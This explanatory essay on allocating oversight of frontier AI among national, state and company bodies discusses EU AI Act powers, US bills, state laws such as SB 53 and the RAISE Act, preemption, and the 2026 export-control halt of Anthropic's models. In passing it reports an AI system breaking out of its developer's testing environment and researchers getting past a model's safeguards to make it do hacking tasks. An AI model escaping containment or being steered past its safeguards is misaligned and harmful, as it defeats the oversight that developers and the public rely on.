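# Dividing oversight of advanced AI among national, regional and company bodies

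## What oversight of AI consists of and how it can be divided

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the authority, in law or in practice, to set rules for AI systems, to find out what they can do, and to restrain or punish the companies that build them. The sharpest disputes concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At the end of 2026, many bodies hold some authority over these developers. The European Commission enforces European Union (EU) rules on general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws. The US Congress has several bills before it but has passed none. The developers are setting up board committees and hiring auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole, and people who agree that AI needs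 oversight disagree about which body should do which part.

### The powers

American law professors Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman argue in *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that policymakers often go wrong by treating regulatory authority as a single power. Setting standards, granting permits, inspecting and enforcing are different functions, and a structure that suits one may work badly for another. For AI, it helps to separate the powers to set rules, demand information, test, approve, halt, investigate, punish and hear appeals.

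Eight powers of oversight can belong to eight separate bodies, as an invented case shows. Larkfield, a company in California, has trained a model and wants to release it in March. Congress has *set a rule* that every large developer must publish a safety framework, meaning a plan for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. A California agency *demands information*, namely Larkfield's records of anything that went wrong during training. A private auditing firm *tests* the model and finds it unusually good at breaking into computer networks. A safety committee of Larkfield's own board *approves* the release. In April the model breaks into the records of a hospital in Albany while doing a job for a customer, and the US Secretary of Commerce *halts* it. A federal board like the ones that study plane crashes *investigates*. A New York regulator *punishes* Larkfield with a fine, and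 a court *hears the appeal*.

The powers to approve and to halt a model's release can both keep the model from users, but they differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If release requires approval, the model stays in the laboratory until the regulator acts, whereas a regulator that can only halt releases must act to keep the model there. Testing can reveal problems the company never looked for, while a demand for information yields what the company already knows or has written down.

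In the Larkfield case, the auditor found the dangerous skill before the release, but the board committee had no duty to act on the finding and the auditor had no duty to tell the Secretary of Commerce. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in the real world, where different parties have the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and no structure connects them. Independent evaluators can examine and warn, but they cannot stop anything. Whoever divides the powers therefore also has to decide who must inform whom.

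One body can also hold most of the oversight powers. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission most of them over general-purpose models. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's text of the Act, it may demand documents and other information from a model's provider. *Article 92* allows it to test the model, with access to the model itself and even its source code. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers its own measures to reduce a risk, the same article allows the Commission to make the offer binding and close the matter. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and the EU's Court of Justice can review them under *Article 101*. However, a developer does not need the Commission's approval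 before releasing a general-purpose model.

American legislators have not settled who should test or approve advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model comes out. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that check a developer's safety practices under a government licence.

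### The three levels

National governments can bind every developer on their territory, and they alone control instruments such as export controls. The FRONTIER Act in its original form of July 2026 would have gone further by allowing the commerce secretary to suspend a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). National governments also have intelligence services, and some have technical staff who test models before release, as at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But they have limited knowledge of what happens inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the obstacles to an audit system that relies mainly on governments: the systems change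 fast, the work is highly specialized, and auditors need continuing access to details that developers do not publish.

Regional bodies are governments and agencies below the national level, such as a US state, a German *Land* or a Chinese province. The EU is above the national level, so it is not counted as regional here. Regional bodies are well placed to see harm in their own hospitals, schools and courts, but for other information they depend on what their laws require developers to report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the frontier AI laws of American states that have such requirements. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. These are small sums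 for a company that spends billions on computing. A state has no export controls or intelligence service, so much of its leverage comes from developers wanting to do business there.

Company bodies are the boards, committees and officers inside a developer with authority over safety decisions. They know more about the developer's AI than national or regional bodies do. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2026) lists trade secrets, knowledge of their own data and model designs, and the ability to pay for the best experts among the advantages of private firms. A company body with real authority can also act faster than any government, because it can end a training run by instructing employees. But it has no authority over other developers, so, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others.

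Whether such a body has real authority depends on its terms, and many are still new. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, it calls for an internal safety team and an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and by January 31, 2027, a first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The external auditor is a borderline case because it is outside the company, but the company chooses it and presumably pays it.

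### Ways of dividing a power

The simplest arrangement is exclusive assignment, in which only one body holds a given power. Article 88 of the EU AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the Commission alone the power to supervise and enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office.

Power is shared when two or more bodies hold the same authority. A US discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have let both federal and state attorneys general seek a court order against a developer. Bodies can also share power by enforcing different parts of the same law. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the EU system a hybrid because the member states and the Commission divide enforcement of the Act between them, even though the Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. Whether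 a power counts as exclusive or shared thus depends on how narrowly it is defined.

Delegation means that a public authority lets another body exercise a power that the authority can take back. The Commission delegates when it appoints independent experts to test a model on its behalf, as Article 92 allows. An American government that licensed verification organizations would also be delegating, since it could withdraw their licences. A safety committee that a company sets up voluntarily is not a delegate of the government, because the government gave it no power and may be unable to stop the company from dissolving it.

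Preemption is the displacement of regional law by national law. It has two main forms: a floor, which forbids regions to be laxer than the national rule, and a ceiling, which forbids them to be stricter. Suppose the national rule gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but no state could allow 30 days. Under a ceiling, New York could not keep its 72-hour deadline. William Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that the two forms affect institutions very differently, because a floor lets other lawmakers set stricter rules while a ceiling leaves a single national decision as the only one anyone makes. He prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice".

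The June 2026 draft came close to setting a ceiling on state regulation of AI development. For three years, it would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people sell and use the finished systems. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most, and warned that many state laws do not clearly separate development from use. None of the three proposals of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift.

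National law can also override regional rules and put little or nothing in their place. Both a floor and a ceiling presuppose a national standard, as *Null Preemption* (2010) points out, and sometimes there isn't one. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress cut back federal control of fares and routes and forbade the states to regulate them instead. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement.

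A ceiling can have exceptions. Camacho and Glicksman wrote in 2019 that the US Clean Air Act barred states from regulating car exhaust, but let California apply for a waiver to set stricter standards and let other states copy any California standard that the federal agency had cleared. The Trump administration had just revoked California's waiver for greenhouse gases. California had written its own standards but needed federal permission to apply them, so its position was in practice close to a delegate's.

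### Losing, accepting and staying

Each of these powers creates losers when someone uses it. A developer loses when an authority tells it to wait, as happened to Anthropic in the summer of 2026, when its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came under US export controls until the government lifted them after a standoff (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A state loses when national law displaces its own. The office of one of the June draft's two sponsors said the draft would reach a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Citizens lose when the rules are stricter or laxer than they wanted. The same decision can harm some of these groups and benefit others. A ceiling defeats California and the Californians who supported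 its law but may please developers, while an order to halt a model has the opposite effect.

Whether losers put up with a decision is related to legitimacy, which has two senses. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to decide. Philosophers disagree about what confers that right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts one well-known answer, that the people bound by a decision must be able to understand the reasons for it and reasonably accept them. In the descriptive sense, a body is legitimate if people *believe* it has the right to decide. A survey can measure that belief without showing that it is correct. Everyone at Larkfield, for example, might wrongly think the board's safety committee is entitled to settle what risks the public should run. If giving power to the states made losers more content, that would be a finding about descriptive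 legitimacy, and someone could accept it and still think the states have no right to regulate AI.

A party can also accept a decision without being committed to the system that produced it. Suppose that a regulator tells Larkfield to delay its next model by three months, and the company accepts the decision and does so. If it then moves its training runs to a country without a regulator, or stops recording test results that the regulator might ask for, it is not committed to the system. Commitment means continuing to adhere to the system when one would gain, at least for now, from leaving or evading it. A committed company can still object to decisions. One that sues over the delay, loses and complies has used the means of challenge that the system offers, and may be more committed than a rival that moved elsewhere without ever complaining. The difference between acceptance and commitment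 matters most when oversight has to work for years, across many models, with companies that can often predict what a regulator will do next.

One argument for dividing oversight among several levels is that those who lose at one level stay committed to the system if they hold power at another. A party that loses a national election but governs a region, for example, still has power to protect and a reason to keep taking part. The evidence for this comes from research on voters and elections, and it may not apply to AI developers. A company can move its work, hide what it knows or gain a decisive lead by breaking the rules once, and a seat on its own safety committee may not be enough to make it accept a national order to stop.

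## The case for a single national authority

The simplest way to divide oversight is to give regions no role. Supporters of this approach think a country should have one set of rules for frontier developers, written and enforced by national bodies. In the United States, these supporters want nearly opposite things from a national authority. Some want modest national rules, mainly to replace state law. Others want a strong national regulator because they think that severe risks cross state borders and that judging them requires classified knowledge.

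### Light rules or a strong regulator

The light-touch camp includes the White House, much of the industry and several free-market think tanks. President Trump made its case in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, and that its companies cannot win while they have to follow "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which start-ups have the most trouble complying with. He also complained that some states make companies build ideology into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some regulate conduct outside their own borders.

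The most serious of these complaints is about borders. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule can change what people in Texas can use, even though Texans cannot vote for California's legislature. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) concludes that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications".

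How much a patchwork of laws burdens developers depends on whether the laws conflict or only differ. A developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines for incident reports by keeping to the shorter one. It could not obey two states if one required it to publish what the other required it to keep secret. Trump's order gives no example of such a conflict between frontier safety laws, which only three states have. The point about start-ups is also weak against those laws, since they apply mainly to the largest developers. It is stronger against general AI laws like Colorado's.

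People in this camp differ on how much to leave to the states. The R Street Institute, in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, complains of "confusing, contradictory, and costly" state laws and agrees with the White House that Congress should create no new body to regulate AI. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields. The Cato Institute divides AI governance into five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and thinks each may need its own mix of federal and state involvement, depending on how far regulating it affects the whole country.

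Supporters of a strong regulator begin with the harm they fear. When six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, one of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and another, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Someone can use a model to attack a power grid in any state, whichever state's law the developer had to follow. A state's law therefore protects or endangers people elsewhere, who have no say in it and bear none of its cost. If each state considers only its own interest, most will be laxer than the country as a whole would want.

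One argument for a national authority is that judging a model's danger can require classified information. To know how much a model adds to the threat of cyberattacks, an evaluator has to know what foreign hackers can already do, and much of that is secret. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. The order provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers, but not with state regulators. A state that wanted to test the same model would have to do so without the NSA's classified information.

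This is a good reason for national bodies to do the most sensitive testing and to decide when to halt a model. It is a weaker reason for them to write all the rules, because a regulator doesn't need a security clearance to require that a company publish a safety framework or report an accident.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into national law and then preempt the states, which could no longer improve on those rules. The proposal would also strengthen CAISI, the federal testing centre.

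### When one rule beats two

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard account of this choice in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem covers goods and services that either central or local governments could provide. If central provision saves no money and no region's choice benefits or harms people in another region, then giving each region the level of provision that suits it best makes people at least as well off as any uniform level would, and normally better off if the regions want different things. People often cite the theorem in favour of local power, but it assumes there are no such spillovers between regions, and both camps believe that AI has large ones.

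An example with two regions shows how large the spillovers have to be. Suppose that each region requires *s* weeks of testing before a model is released, and chooses its own *s*. A region gains *a·s − s²/2* from its own rule, where *a* is how much it values caution. Each week of testing does less good than the one before, and after *a* weeks the harm from further delay outweighs the added safety. The cautious region has *a* = 8 and the relaxed region has *a* = 4. Each region also gains *k* for every week that the other requires, because a developer that finds a fault during one region's tests will fix it for everyone.

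If the regions choose separately, each considers only its own gain. The cautious region requires 8 weeks and gets 8 × 8 − 8²/2 = 32 from its rule. The relaxed region requires 4 weeks and gets 4 × 4 − 4²/2 = 8. Spillovers add 4*k* to the cautious region's gain and 8*k* to the relaxed region's, so the total is 40 + 12*k*.

A planner who cared about both regions equally would also count the *k* that each week brings to the neighbour. The planner would require 8 + *k* weeks in one region and 4 + *k* in the other, for a total of 40 + 12*k* + *k*². This is the best possible outcome, and the total under separate rules is *k*² lower. If the planner had to impose a single rule, the best one would be 6 + *k* weeks, for a total of 36 + 12*k* + *k*², which is 4 below the best outcome whatever *k* is.

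| Spillover *k* | Separate rules | One rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

A single rule is better than separate rules once the spillover, *k*, exceeds 2. Under a single rule, each region ends up 2 weeks away from the rule that would be best for it, and that error depends only on how much the regions disagree. Under separate rules, each region stops *k* weeks too early, so the error grows with the spillover. In general, a single rule is better when *k* is more than half the difference between the two values of *a*. Regions that want similar things lose little by sharing a rule, so even a small spillover is enough to justify one.

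Both American camps can use this model, but they disagree about the sign of *k*. Supporters of a strong regulator think *k* is positive, because California's strictness protects everyone and states left alone will be too lax. The light-touch camp in effect thinks *k* is negative, because that strictness delays or spoils products for everyone, so states left alone will be too strict. The loss from separate rules is *k*² whichever sign is right, so both camps can support a single national rule. They would still disagree about what it should be, since the best single rule is 9 weeks of testing if *k* = 3 and 3 weeks if *k* = −3.

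One region can also lose even when the total rises. When *k* is 3, moving from separate rules to one rule raises the total from 76 to 81. The cautious region goes from 44 to 58.5, but the relaxed region falls from 32 to 22.5 because it must accept 9 weeks of testing when it wanted 4. The relaxed region would gain only if *k* were above about 8.5. The cautious region could fully compensate the relaxed one and still be better off, but a national rule doesn't require it to.

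The model assumes that the national government knows *a* and *k* and chooses the best rule honestly. It leaves out the cost to a company of following two sets of rules, which is the light-touch camp's main complaint, and, on the other side, what everyone might learn from seeing two rules tried. Regions in the model do not compete to attract companies. Each week of testing adds the same *k* no matter how little the other region does, but with a catastrophic risk, everyone's safety might depend on the laxest region. The model also compares only two arrangements and omits a third, a national minimum that lets regions be stricter. The example clarifies the disagreement between the two camps but does not settle it, because neither has offered a number for *k*.

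### Attempts to displace state law

Congress first tried the bluntest form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed it from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget law, by a 99–1 vote in July 2025, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed. The 99–1 vote was a heavy defeat for this form of preemption, but it does not show that 99 senators opposed a national standard, since a senator who wanted a strong national regulator also had reason to reject a moratorium that created none.

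Trump tried to get some of the same result without Congress through an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he relied on lawsuits and money. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws would lose some of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that passed no conflicting AI law or signed an agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasted.

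The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs. But the order set no safety rule for developers, so a state could lose money for keeping a protection that the federal government had not replaced. Trump promised that the bill he would ask Congress to pass would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but the Task Force had no such list of exceptions.

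In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own AI purchases. The framework included no request for a new rulemaking body. About the closest it came to the case for a strong regulator was a request that Congress make sure national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models.

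On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. It would ban state rules about model development for three years, as the light-touch camp wanted, in exchange for some of the oversight that the other camp wanted. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed independent verification organization to check it. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. CAISI would license the verifiers and receive $100 million a year for its work.

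Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In its original form, it came closest to what supporters of a strong regulator want. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would write detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on companies that had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion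 on AI development over three years. Breaking the transparency rules could cost $1 million per violation per day, so a long violation would cost far more than under the state laws.

The preemption in the original FRONTIER Act was narrower than in the June draft. It barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas the bill regulated, namely transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could still help enforce the national rules by choosing to receive the companies' reports and suing over violations, though *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would pause a state's lawsuit while the federal attorney general pursued the same violations.

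AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write the main rules. The largest developers could then have waited up to a year after the first verifier got its licence before hiring one. If state duties had ended when the bill became law, developers might have faced neither set of rules for many months.

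From the moratorium to the original FRONTIER Act, the bills in Congress took progressively less power from the states and offered them more in return. Progress was still slow, and in September, according to Saxena, Obernolte was still hoping for a committee hearing in November. By December the sponsors had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws.

### Approval without a licensing law

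While Congress debated, the executive branch acquired something close to the power to approve new models. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework behind it when Conner wrote in October 2026, so outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it kept companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

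The framework came out of the June 2 executive order, which directed several agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. Under another clause, this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Writers at Just Security thought the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and expected courts to block any attempt.

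Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its newest public model, Fable 5, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do hacking tasks that they should have prevented. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

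The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said other models on the market could already do the same things, as did more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders could not judge which side was right. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 in exchange for Anthropic agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

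Next, the government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of to the public as planned. OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Conner, who recounts these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic.

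A developer can still legally release a model without asking the government. But if it expects the government might halt an unapproved model within hours, it has good reason to ask first. The power to halt then works much like the power to approve, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. The evidence for this comes from two companies within about a month, and OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release even without Anthropic's example. Still, people with very different politics read the events the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also describes an involuntary system of preapproval.

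The episode also showed that a national authority's reach is limited. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised one as free from the risk of export controls. Another article in Lawfare treats these launches as responses to the American order. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the launches' timing and marketing. But the launches point to a limit in the argument for a strong national regulator. If risks that cross borders are a reason to move power from California to Washington, they are also a reason to move some of it to an international body.

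### A single point of failure

Critics of a single authority say that its failures affect everyone, and the events of 2026 gave them examples. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. Within a few months, the administration had opposed strict rules for AI companies, forced two models off the market and let them return. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, told Politico that the government had dismissed the risks beforehand and so had not hired the experts it needed. Khan called the result an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted.

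Abuse is a more worrying possibility than incompetence. The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was partly meant to punish the company. Nobody has proved this, and Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action for good reasons. But Conner imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that decides whether a company may earn money from its model can demand concessions in return, and that it might begin with safety measures and end with control over what the model may say.

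A single regulator can also be captured. Developers have only one office to lobby, and if they win it over, no state agency with its own rules can take a different view. The original FRONTIER Act partly guarded against this by requiring a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

The best reply is that these are faults of an authority without rules, which a law can supply. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it. The original FRONTIER Act shows what such a law could look like. The commerce secretary could suspend a model provisionally for 45 days. A longer suspension would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and would end after 90 days unless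 the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, which would make it harder to get around these limits with export controls.

National power can also be divided among agencies. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to define each agency's role by statute and advises against choosing a single lead agency for AI, because the candidates do different things. It admits that a statute cannot stop a future administration from behaving differently, but companies and courts would have a clear standard to hold it to. Supporters of national authority can add that California's frontier AI law did not protect Anthropic from a federal export order in June 2026. Courts and Congress are better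 placed than states to restrain a president who misuses a national power.

This reply works better against a government that does too much than against one that does too little. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would only have to consider it. The sponsors' summary describes a hearing for a developer that objects to an order, but no procedure for anyone who thinks the secretary should have issued one. A secretary who wanted to please the industry, or did not believe the warning, could let the model stay on the market. The same law would bar states from adding their own safety duties in the areas it covered.

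## The case for regional power above a national minimum

Many people who want a strong national regulator would have Congress set minimum standards and leave each state free to be stricter. State officials could then act even if a commerce secretary ignored a warning. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organizations asked for mandatory federal standards but urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". A week later, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked for federal oversight of safety testing that would still let states oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

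This camp therefore agrees with the supporters of a single authority that Congress should act, but disagrees about which state powers Congress should remove in return. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June 2026 draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

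### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*) requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because the model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

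Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The act also protects employees who report dangers, but it gives no official the power to approve or halt a model.

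New York's RAISE Act began as a broader law and ended up close to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with the legislature to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

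New York kept some differences, though. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. That office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it can respond to a new kind of danger without waiting for the legislature. It shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

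Illinois has the same deadline and maximum penalty as New York, but also requires audits. From 2028, large developers will need an annual independent audit of their compliance, as Tam explains in *United States*. SB 53 only requires them to describe how they use outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it in May 2026, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

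Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rule instead, even if that means reporting only to the federal government. Breaking the federal rule would then also violate SB 53, so California could still sue if the federal government did not. But if the incident reports went only to the federal government, California might not know it had reason to sue. New York's office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

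California gives its own cities less freedom to regulate AI than it claims for itself. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state has more than 480 cities, and its legislature evidently did not want a developer to face different rules in San Francisco and Mountain View. The White House makes much the same argument against a patchwork of state laws, and California rejects it. The two positions are consistent if states have the staff to judge frontier models and cities do not. But the case for state power then depends on what state agencies can do, and a general preference for local government adds little to it.

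### Acting first and learning from differences

The simplest argument for regional power is that states have acted while Congress has not. California's law had been in force for eleven months by the time Congress had three serious bills before it. California has since passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. Under the recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive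 self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

States can also use laws that are not specific to AI. On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT's design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger although OpenAI advertised it as safe (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). More states may soon join in. Democrats won full control of six more states in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

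Legislating quickly can lead to mistakes, and New York had to rewrite its law before it took effect. Supporters of regional power can reasonably reply that a mistake in one state's law does less harm than a mistake in a national law, and that New York corrected its own within months.

This leads to the idea of states as laboratories, where one state tries a rule and others copy it if it works. New York took much of the final text of its law from California's, and Anthropic's draft of a federal bill also borrows California's language. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks.

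States have learned much less from each other's results. Hochul agreed to follow California's model in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so she cannot have been responding to its results. Because the laws are now so similar, states also have fewer differences to learn from. The most useful experiments are probably New York's shorter deadline, which starts in 2027, and the Illinois audits, which start in 2028.

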